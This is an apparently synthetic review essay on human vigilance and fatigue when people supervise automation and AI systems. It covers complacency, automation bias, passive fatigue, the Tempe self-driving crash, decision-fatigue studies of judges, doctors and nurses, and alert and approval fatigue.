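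Many laboratory tasks last a few minutes, because researchers have found ways to produce a decline quickly. Shalev considers it an open question whether this is the same phenomenon as a decline that develops over an hour. Researchers also make signals common, or encourage false alarms, so that they can calculate d′ and c reliably. Klein and Feltmate point out that this makes the task less like the real work that prompted the research. In real work, calculating them may be impractical. If a developer's agent proposes one dangerous command a month, it would take more than eight years to collect 50 from the start of her shifts and 50 from the end for comparison.

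## Tired people monitoring automation and taking its advice

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves. In a modern cockpit or control room, a machine does most of the detecting, and the operator has to notice its errors, which may be months apart. The machine's good record also gives her a reason to stop looking. If she misses a failure, she may have been tired, or alert but convinced that there was nothing to find.

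### Complacency and bias

Suppose a radiologist reads chest scans with an AI system that outlines possible tumours. For three months, it has outlined every tumour she has found herself. She begins to skim the areas it leaves blank, and overlooks a small tumour in one of them. This is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. On the next scan, the system outlines an old scar. A scan from ten years ago shows the same scar and is one click away, but she orders a biopsy without opening it. This is *automation bias*, which means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself.

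Complacency and automation bias overlap, since in both cases the radiologist didn't look at something she could have looked at. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that attention is central to both. But bias can also occur without complacency. If the radiologist had opened the earlier scans, seen that the scar hadn't changed, and ordered the biopsy anyway because the system's recommendation seemed so certain, she would have checked enough but still given the recommendation too much weight.

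She could make all these mistakes even when well rested, because they reflect what she has learned from three months of correct outlines. The review found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

Checking "too little" is harder to define, because even someone who checks sensibly will miss some failures. Suppose a plant operator's other duties leave him time to look at a gauge only once every ten minutes, and a typical fault shows on it for five minutes. He will miss about half of the faults even if he divides his time perfectly. Before calling him complacent, researchers need a standard for how often he should look, or at least a comparison with people who do the same work and notice more faults.

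### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared how well people monitored automation when its reliability was constant and when it varied. In their flight simulation, people steered an aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. People had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine was constant were much worse than the others at noticing its failures. Overall, they noticed 33% of them, compared with 82% among people whose routine varied.

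Both groups had worked on the same tasks for the same time, so time on task alone cannot explain the gap. Nor can difficulty reading the gauges, because when Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. Complacency seems to have developed only when people also had other tasks to attend to. This fits Kurzban's opportunity-cost account fairly well, because looking at the steering task was more useful than checking a gauge that the routine was already monitoring.

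Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which is far worse than most real automation. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman used a routine that failed only once in a half-hour session. When people also had to steer and manage fuel, fewer of them noticed the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. Fatigue could explain this, but people who met the late failure had also watched the automation work faultlessly for longer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing tired operators on a machine they had never seen before and rested operators on one they knew had worked perfectly for half an hour.

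### Passive fatigue behind the wheel

Desmond and Hancock's *Active and passive fatigue states* contrasts *active fatigue*, which comes from continuous adjustment, such as steering and braking on a crowded motorway, with the *passive fatigue* of long monitoring. They thought passive fatigue developed over several hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all".

It may develop much faster than that. Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, put 108 students in a driving simulator for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind. Another sat in a fully automated car and only had to watch for a warning that the automation had failed, which never came. A third drove normally. The students correcting for wind found the drive the most demanding and became the most distressed. Those in the automated car found it the least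 demanding but lost the most *task engagement*, a questionnaire measure that combines energy, interest in the task and concentration.

A second experiment, with 168 students, tested whether this affected safety. After 10 or 30 minutes, the wind stopped and the automation switched off, so everyone was driving normally on a straight road. Two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them. Students who had been in the automated car took 1.38 seconds on average to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had driven in the wind. At 50 miles an hour, the 0.16-second difference between the automated and normal groups adds about three and a half metres to the stopping distance. Most drivers in every group hit the van, including all 28 who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car.

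Complacency cannot easily explain these slow reactions, because no automation was running when the van appeared. Lack of practice might explain them, since students from the automated car had steered the simulator for only five and a half minutes in total, including a short practice drive, at least ten minutes less than everyone else. They kept their position in the lane more steadily than the students from the wind group, so they were not simply clumsy, but Saxby and colleagues point out that drivers who steer steadily are not necessarily alert.

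If passive fatigue was responsible, reactions should have been slower after 30 minutes of automation than after 10. The paper reports more collisions after the longer drives, but no effect of drive length on reaction times. The students from the automated car reported trying about as hard as those who had driven normally, so they do not seem to have given up on the task. Automation probably made them less alert, but the experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from fatigue and how much from having just taken over the wheel.

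### Two hours with four drones

A tired person might save effort by accepting a machine's answers. In an experiment in Florida, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two events a minute on average. An automated aid recommended answers in two of their tasks, which were counting the diamonds among other shapes on a map and deciding whether to authorise a strike on tanks that the aid had marked as hostile. Friendly tanks looked only slightly different from hostile ones. The aid was right about 87% of the time for half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

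By the end, task engagement had dropped by 1.3 standard deviations, a very large change. Yet the students agreed with the aid less on the tank task as the session went on, particularly if they had the less reliable aid. Agreement on the counting task showed no clear trend. Among students with the less reliable aid, accuracy at identifying tanks held roughly steady for 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour. It recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearly at the end of their routes. The quick recovery suggests that they had been trying less hard.

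The researchers had expected tired students to rely on the aid more. They later suggested that evaluating its recommendations is itself a task, which tired people may avoid by ignoring the aid. The students may also have been learning. At first they agreed with the aid more often than it was right, so agreeing somewhat less would have been sensible, but by the end they agreed with it less often than it was right.

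Agreement with the aid can also fall without people checking more carefully. The tank task had only two possible answers, so someone who guesses will agree with the aid half the time. Suppose a student agrees with it on 85% of images, then gets tired and starts guessing on a third of them. Her agreement falls to about 73%, even though she is examining fewer images. How engaged or distressed students felt did not predict how much they relied on the aid in the second hour. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that tired people simply follow the aid more, but it does not show that fatigue makes them sceptical.

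### Whether tired people accept advice more readily

An experiment in Berlin tested this more directly. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. The students could open readings to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong. It gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions, then a wrong one. Half the students received the wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

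The students felt much sleepier at night, but they checked the aid more, opening 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day. They also took longer to order a repair, 22.7 seconds compared with 19.6. Sleepiness could explain why they were slower, but not why they opened more readings. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

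These numbers are small. If sleepiness made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4%. If one more sleepy student had accepted the wrong diagnosis and one fewer rested student had, that probability would have been 22%. The evidence for the difference in checking is somewhat stronger because the researchers compared the same people during the day and at night.

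The daytime results also illustrate complacency in rested people. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 76% of the necessary readings, and they checked less as the session went on. For the wrong diagnosis itself, they opened only 62%. The nine who rejected it had opened an average of 95%, and they opened every reading before rejecting it.

The students checked more at night, but they also rated the work as more effortful and were slower to confirm a communication link, a secondary task that came up about twice a minute. They seem to have known that they were impaired and protected the task they considered most important. They could do this because verifying a diagnosis took only a few clicks and the system broke down about six times in 40 minutes. The researchers suggested that sleepy people may check more only when their workload is low. A radiologist with sixty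 scans waiting might not be able to compensate this way.

*Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues) used the same simulation to test 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake beforehand. Before the aid first gave wrong advice, the 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The 5 a.m. group also took more steps to verify the wrong advice than to verify correct advice, while the 5 p.m. group verified both to the same extent. This supports the Berlin result, although the difference between the two groups' patterns was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

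However, the extra checking did not help the early group. When the aid gave correct advice, 89% of repairs were correct. When it gave wrong advice, only 17% were, with no detectable difference between the early and afternoon groups. The participants had trained on the simulation for less than an hour, so they may have opened the right readings without knowing how to interpret them. Counting how often people check can therefore overstate how safely they work.

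Participants also did a separate test in which they steered, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning lights. When the steering was difficult, people at 5 a.m. noticed 64% of the red lights, compared with 85% at 5 p.m. This was the only clear difference among many comparisons, so it could be a fluke. But the participants generally considered the lights their least important task, which people protecting their main task would be expected to neglect. A developer whose main task is writing her own code might neglect an AI agent's work for the same reason, whereas the Berlin students had little to do except supervise.

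There is also some evidence that tired people hand more work to machines. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012), drivers could choose when to switch on full automation, and fatigued drivers were more likely to do so. But handing over a task is a different decision from accepting a recommendation, and fatigue could affect one without affecting the other. A driver who switches on automation to rest her arms does not necessarily believe that the car is right, and she may still watch the road.

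There is little direct evidence, but it does not support the common assumption that tired people accept whatever a machine recommends. People who know they are sleepy may even check more, at least when checking is easy. However, the experiments in Berlin and at 5 a.m. varied sleep loss and time of day, not how much mental work people had done. The Berlin students used the aid for two hours in each session with no detectable decline in their average checking, but two hours is much shorter than a working day. Checking a life-support system is also far easier than properly checking a program or legal argument written by an AI system, which may take an hour and a good deal of knowledge.

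A more convincing experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose rested radiologists accept a wrong outline 20% of the time and tired ones 30% of the time, a difference that would matter a great deal to patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 290 people in each group if each person received one wrong outline. They could instead give fewer people many wrong outlines, but those people would soon learn to distrust the system. In the experiment by Clegg and colleagues, the two groups inspected the levels about equally often once the aid had failed.

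### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

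The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake during the first second of an emergency, because engineers were worried about false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

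That left the operator as the main safeguard. Video showed her looking down towards where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that fatigue was not a factor and described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

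Of these explanations, distraction has the best evidence, because a camera recorded it. Slow reactions alone would not have caused the crash. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet from the woman. Suppose the operator had seen her then and taken 1.38 seconds to brake, like the students in Saxby's automated car. The car would have travelled about 90 feet before the operator braked and another 75 feet while stopping, leaving almost 80 feet to spare. This assumes the operator could have recognised the woman at that distance in the dark, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

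Complacency plausibly explains why she looked away, but the evidence for it is less direct. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a familiar route. But she had been distracted throughout the trip, so if the car's reliability had made her complacent, that probably happened on earlier trips. Some people also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars. The case for complacency would be stronger if she had watched the road more carefully when she was new to the job or driving the car herself. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* states only that complacency "can lead to distraction" among people who supervise test vehicles.

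To check for fatigue, the investigators reconstructed what the operator had been doing since 15 March. This is a sensible way to look for lost sleep, but it is less useful for detecting passive fatigue, which can affect someone who has slept well. Passive fatigue still fits the facts poorly, because it should have increased during the trip, and she was distracted from the beginning. She may have been bored with the job after many similar shifts, but that would not mean she was fatigued that evening. The NTSB also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the risk of complacency, which Uber could have foreseen in any operator, however well rested.

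### Lost practice

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only monitor a process gradually lose the skills they would need to run it themselves. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the process on an ordinary day. This loss of skill can develop over months or years in people who are never tired, and they need practice, not rest, to regain their skills.

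In the last 40 minutes of each session of the Berlin experiment, the students had to diagnose faults without the aid. Those who had used a version that also carried out the repairs had more trouble with this at night than during the day. Two hours is too short to forget how to diagnose a fault, so they were probably slow to readjust to working manually while sleepy. An operator who has not diagnosed a fault by hand for two years would have a harder time, even when well rested.

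## Whether long runs of decisions lower their quality

People who monitor a plant may go a whole day without having to decide anything, but other overseers approve or refuse one case after another. Many people assume that these overseers judge later cases less well than earlier ones. *Decision fatigue* is the hypothesis that a long run of decisions shifts later ones toward easier or default choices.

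Suppose a bank employee reviews payments that software has blocked as possible fraud. To release one, she has to phone the customer and write a note, while leaving it blocked takes one click. A researcher testing decision fatigue should name "leave it blocked" as the default before looking at any records. The hypothesis then predicts that she will choose it more often after sixty decisions than after five, as long as the payments are alike. If she doesn't, the prediction has failed. If she instead releases more payments as the day goes on, the researcher cannot then redefine releasing as the default because it leads to fewer complaints.

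The morning and evening payments have to be alike because fraud may be more common in the evening, and the reviewer should then block more payments even if she isn't tired. Even a real shift toward the default would not prove that her decisions got worse, because she may have released too many payments in the morning. To measure quality, the researcher would have to know which payments were fraudulent, and hardly any research on decision fatigue has had that kind of information.

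### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. Each judge heard about 23 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. The rate returned to about 65% after the next break.

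Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, so that they chose the default of refusing, which leaves the prisoner where he is. Refusing did seem easier, since refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But each break brought both food and rest, so the study could not separate the effects of tiredness from those of hunger or a bad mood.

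The comparison also requires that prisoners heard late in a session were similar to those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and learned that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger's team replied that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as large.

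Glöckner's own objection concerns the length of cases. He simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and decides all of them correctly, granting 36%. She works in one-hour sessions and does not start a case that would overrun. Granting takes longer than refusing, so with five minutes left she has time for 46% of the cases she would refuse but only 12% of those she would grant. As a result, only about 13% of the cases she hears at that point end in the prisoner's favour. The long case she put off then opens the next session and raises the success rate there. A graph of her rulings looks much like the real one, although the time of the hearing did not affect how she decided any case.

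This explanation works best if judges can guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Even when judges could not guess, Glöckner's simulation produced a drop of about 15 percentage points, because Danziger's team had left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which were more often long and successful. He estimates that case length could account for 15 to 45 points of the roughly 65-point drop. Case length does not easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning.

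Newer data from the same parole system show a smaller decline. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, covers 804 parole rulings. The success rate fell from about 60% to 30% over a session. Prisoners heard later were again less likely to have a lawyer but were similar in the other 11 respects checked. The decline remained when the researchers compared prisoners with the same representation. The team also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' time management was the main cause.

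Meier and colleagues also followed what happened to the prisoners, so theirs is one of the few studies that bear on the quality of the decisions. Each place further back in a session lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points and raised his chance of returning to prison by 0.9 points. They conclude that early release makes prisoners less likely to return, which would mean that the extra refusals late in a session did harm.

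This effect is suspiciously large, though. Taken literally, it means that of every 100 prisoners whom judges refused because of a late hearing, 64 later returned to prison *because* of the refusal. Yet only about half of the prisoners who served their full sentences returned at all. The estimate is very imprecise (the 95% interval runs from roughly 13 to 115), so the true figure may be much lower. Prisoners heard late may also have been more likely to reoffend anyway, and judges may have noticed something at the hearing that the files did not record. Meier and colleagues consider this unlikely because their data cover most of what judges are legally supposed to consider. If they are wrong, some of the late refusals were good decisions by judges who were not especially tired.

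### Which option is the easy one

Refusal is a natural default for a parole judge, but in medicine it is often unclear which choice is easier, and researchers may be tempted to decide after seeing the results. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, tried to avoid this by predicting how prescribing of five kinds of drug would change during the day. A doctor can end a visit quickly by prescribing what the patient wants, so they expected prescriptions for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (sedatives for anxiety and insomnia) to rise. Persuading someone to take a drug that might prevent illness years later takes more effort, so they expected prescriptions for osteoporosis drugs and statins, which lower cholesterol, to fall.

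Their main analysis covered 262,456 visits to 2,909 Australian doctors. After 15 more patients, roughly an average day's work, the odds of prescribing antibiotics were 8.7% higher, or about one extra prescription per hundred patients. The odds were 22% lower for statins and 25% lower for osteoporosis drugs. All three changes matched the predictions and also appeared in data from a decade earlier. But opioid prescriptions did not change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly, though not in the earlier data.

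After finding no increase, Maier and colleagues suggested that prescribing opioids might not be the default in Australia after all, because the rules there are stricter than in the United States, where earlier studies had found an increase. That explanation may well be right, but the lack of an increase should count against decision fatigue, since an increase would have supported it, at least until somebody tests the explanation on other data.

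The three successful predictions have another possible explanation. The data did not show which patients had booked in advance. People with sudden infections may take whatever appointments are left in the afternoon, while people coming for a routine cholesterol check may prefer the morning. Doctors would then prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins later in the day even if they never got tired.

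The same difficulty affects *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits that began between 8 and 9 a.m. and 8.0% of those between 4 and 5 p.m. Referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Antibiotics for respiratory infections and X-rays for back pain showed no consistent trend, although the researchers had chosen both because earlier work suggested that decision fatigue affects them.

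Gutman and colleagues interpret the decline in sick leave as tired doctors choosing what suited the army. But tired doctors could just as easily grant sick leave, since it satisfies the soldier and ends the visit. Maier and colleagues made the same argument about antibiotics. Soldiers who wake up ill also probably go to the clinic in the morning, which could explain the decline without fatigue. Emergency referrals fell from 3.0% to 2.4% after lunch, as expected if doctors had recovered during a break. However, the analysis did not adjust for how ill the patients were at different hours, so the drop is weak evidence.

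### Nurses on the telephone

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) dealt with most of these problems in advance. The study used records from a Swedish national medical advice line, where nurses talk to callers for a median of about seven minutes and rate how urgently each one needs to see someone in person, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The researchers first explored 203,100 calls to work out how best to test the hypothesis. They then specified their predictions, exclusion rules and analysis, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

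The advice line passes each call to an available nurse, without sorting calls by type or severity. Early in the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and both groups take calls from the same queue. In the new data, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4 calls for the afternoon nurses. The same staff work both shifts on different days. Callers were therefore assigned to tired or rested nurses almost at random, and differences between callers or times of day were unlikely to be mistaken for effects of fatigue.

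The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. They used only busy periods, in which a nurse took at least five calls before the break and at least five after it, with no more than five minutes between calls on each side.

Andersson and colleagues reasoned that a tired nurse finds it harder to gather information, so she asks fewer questions and relies more on what is usually true of similar callers. Their first hypothesis was that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common urgency rating for a given type of complaint. For example, a nurse who tells most people with back pain to see someone within a couple of days would give that answer even more often when tired. The researchers also predicted higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is a safe way to avoid further questions.

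| Comparison | Outcome | Difference when more tired (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift and start of shift | Choosing the usual rating | Odds 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 67 |
| End of shift and start of shift | Urgency | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break and after it | Choosing the usual rating | Odds 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 26 |
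| Before a break and after it | Urgency | 0.04 standard deviations lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) | 48 |

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 22 means the data were 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. By this measure, all four tests gave strong evidence against decision fatigue.

The Bayes factor of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis is assumed to predict. The test allowed for differences of ten steps or more on a five-step scale. Because it treated huge differences as likely, even a small difference in the predicted direction counts against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis had instead predicted differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size the study was designed to detect, the Bayes factor would be about 1.4 in favour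 of fatigue, which is no real evidence either way.

The intervals suggest that nurses rated callers at most about 0.10 standard deviations more urgent at the end of a shift, or a seventh of a step on the scale. If a nurse normally chooses her usual rating for half of her calls, tiredness raised that share to 55% at most. Around breaks, where the parole judges' decisions had changed dramatically, the nurses' ratings changed slightly in the opposite direction to both predictions.

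In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think the increase is probably due to a change in who calls or in which clinics are open, but researchers who looked only at the time of day could easily have attributed it to decision fatigue.

The researchers do not claim to have ruled out decision fatigue. The effect could be too weak for their study to detect, or it could appear only in some kinds of work. The nurses all worked at one organisation, with its own training and guidelines, so they may not be typical. The researchers also did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they inferred breaks from gaps between calls, which the nurses could have spent on paperwork.

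They also could not check whether the ratings were correct. Tired nurses might choose less consistently without changing their average choice, as the tired students did in Mullette-Gillman's gambling experiment. The nurses would then give each rating as often as before but more often to the wrong callers, which neither of the Swedish measures is designed to detect.

### Why other studies find an effect

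A review of research on health workers seems to contradict the Swedish result. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests of decision fatigue, 45% showed a significant effect. The reviewers also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

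If medical decisions did not change during the day, only about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. Selective publication and the freedom to choose among outcomes would both raise that figure. For example, a team that tries five unrelated outcomes has a 23% chance of at least one false positive. But these problems seem unlikely to explain all of the 45%, so decisions probably do change during the day in many workplaces.

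That is compatible with the Swedish result because most such studies do not compare similar cases. The nurses' urgency ratings rose towards the evening, yet tired and rested nurses who took calls from the same queue gave nearly the same ratings. A study that used only the time of day would have been counted among the 45%. With two million visits, as in the Israeli army clinics, even a trivial change in which patients come in will be statistically significant.

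Some of the 45% may also be real fatigue. The Swedish nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with a half-hour lunch, one or two shorter breaks and nearly five minutes between calls, part of which they spent on notes. But in a British survey cited in the prescribing study, 77% of general practitioners took no break during four-hour clinics. An earlier study of 150 nurses found that they made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break, according to *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026). A strong effect on decisions in general now looks unlikely, but a modest effect in jobs with few breaks is still plausible.

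Choudhury and Saravanan treat decision fatigue as established. They extract ten causes and eleven effects from 23 articles in medicine, finance, law and other fields. They mention the Swedish result, but take it mainly as a reason to study how the effect varies between settings. Their list is a useful source of hypotheses, but it is a weak test of whether the effect exists, because they selected articles about decision fatigue or declining performance.

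Decisions might also wear people down over a week rather than a day. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, followed 43 hospital doctors over 1,306 working days and counted events that might reflect poor decisions, such as prescribing two drugs that counteract each other. They chose the events by discussion because medicine has no agreed measure of decision fatigue. These events did not become significantly more common as doctors worked more days in a row.

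The odds of at least one event in a day did rise by about 11% for each extra patient a doctor had, which Kruer and colleagues see as a warning about workload. But a doctor with more patients also has more opportunities for something to go wrong. Events occurred on 23% of days, and the median load was 13 patients. If every patient carried the same risk, about 2% a day, a fourteenth patient would raise the odds of an event by about 9% even if the doctor treated everyone equally well. The study therefore gives little reason to think that busy doctors made worse decisions about each patient.

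### Deciding on AI recommendations all day

For someone who reviews AI recommendations, the default may be to accept, because accepting takes one click and refusing may mean writing an explanation or doing the work herself. If so, the hypothesis predicts that she will accept more recommendations, including more of the bad ones, as her decisions mount up. But if her company blames her for every mistake she lets through, the easiest choice might be to pass doubtful cases to a supervisor, and tiredness would make her do that more often. Researchers would have to establish the default for each workplace before studying how choices change, perhaps by timing each option during the first hour of reviewers' shifts.

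Her acceptance rate could also rise because she is learning how reliable the system is, so a rise alone would not show fatigue. Breaks could help separate the two causes. A half-hour lunch does not make her forget the system's record, so if her acceptance rate rose all morning, dropped after lunch and rose again, fatigue would be the more likely cause. A company could also copy the Swedish design by randomly assigning recommendations to reviewers who are starting or finishing a shift. If it included some recommendations it knew were wrong, it could measure the quality of decisions as well as the acceptance rate.

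The studies of judges, doctors and nurses did not do this. The Swedish nurses used a decision-support system that guided them through a caller's symptoms, but Andersson and colleagues had no data on how the nurses used it. The study of students in Florida who supervised simulated drones came closer. On the tank task, the students agreed with the aid less over time. If accepting is the default, decision fatigue should have made them agree more, although learning or guessing could explain the decline. For developers who approve an AI agent's requests, habituation to the prompts also complicates the question.

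## Repeated alerts and approval requests

Many people at work see nearly the same message again and again, whereas judges and nurses decide a new case each time. For example, a doctor opens a patient's record and sees a reminder about a flu vaccine, or a developer's coding agent asks for the fifteenth time to run the tests. *Alert fatigue* is growing neglect of warnings that are frequent and mostly unimportant. *Approval fatigue* is the equivalent neglect of approval requests from AI agents, and both can occur in people who are not tired.

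### Alerts in clinics and hospitals

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss most alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much to take in and can't pick out the alerts that matter. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year and accepted 19% of them.

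Clinicians with more patients or more visits in a year accepted reminders about as often as other clinicians. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of her reminders would accept 14% if she received one more per visit, or 18% if the share of repeated reminders rose by five points.

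At these rates, an extra reminder does not increase the number a clinician acts on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.60 per visit. If she gets four and accepts 14%, she acts on 0.56. Perhaps clinicians only have time to deal with about one reminder every two visits, however many appear. That limit would apply just as much to a rested clinician.

The lack of a workload effect is weaker evidence against fatigue than it seems, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician on busy and quiet days. A quarter of the clinicians had 630 visits a year or fewer. Some of these may have worked at the clinics only one day a week but seen a full list of patients that day, and been as tired by the evening as anyone else.

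The finding about repeats has a different weakness. If a declined reminder comes back when the clinician next opens the record, clinicians who decline more reminders will get more repeats, even if repetition has no effect on them. Clinicians declined 88% of repeats when they had declined the original reminder and 52% when they had accepted it. The difference could be habit, but a patient who refused a vaccine in October may well refuse it again in December. Nobody reviewed whether the clinicians had been right to decline.

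To test whether clinicians become desensitised to reminders, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new ones from the month they were introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, presumably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. This is some evidence against a slow loss of response over months. But the clinicians had already seen thousands of reminders in the same format, so they may have been ignoring new ones from the first day. An earlier study of alerts about clinical trials, which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find that the response rate fell, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

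There is plenty of evidence that hospital staff neglect alerts, but less about why. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from monitors that patients wear, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and in a few hospitals they switched alarms off. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that came at the wrong moment, for example when they had opened a chart to look up something else. But people can also neglect alerts without finding them tiring. One of the clinicians said that the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, so "there's no fatigue involved there".

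### Warnings that people stop noticing

Research on computer security gives better evidence of habituation, partly because some of the experiments involved too few warnings to tire anyone. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, too early for fatigue to explain the drop. However, a weaker brain response to a familiar warning does not necessarily change behaviour, since someone may recognise the warning at a glance and still obey it.

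In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues had 102 students install and rank three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The students saw about five warnings a day, and more than a third of these included a dangerous permission. They rejected 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 64% at the end.

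Five warnings a day are not tiring, but the students could have become careless for reasons other than habituation. They may have lost interest in the study, learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, or wanted to avoid having to choose another app after rejecting one. Vance and colleagues could separate some of this from habituation because they had randomly assigned the students to two kinds of warning. Rejections fell from 87% to 55% in the group whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% in the group whose warning kept changing its colours, layout or animation. Both groups had the same chance to get bored or to learn that the risk was not real, so the 21-point gap between them, about two-thirds of the first group's decline, is probably due to the unchanging appearance.

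The students also rejected dangerous apps more often after a day or more without warnings. Habituation and fatigue both fade with rest, so recovery after a break does not prove that someone was tired.

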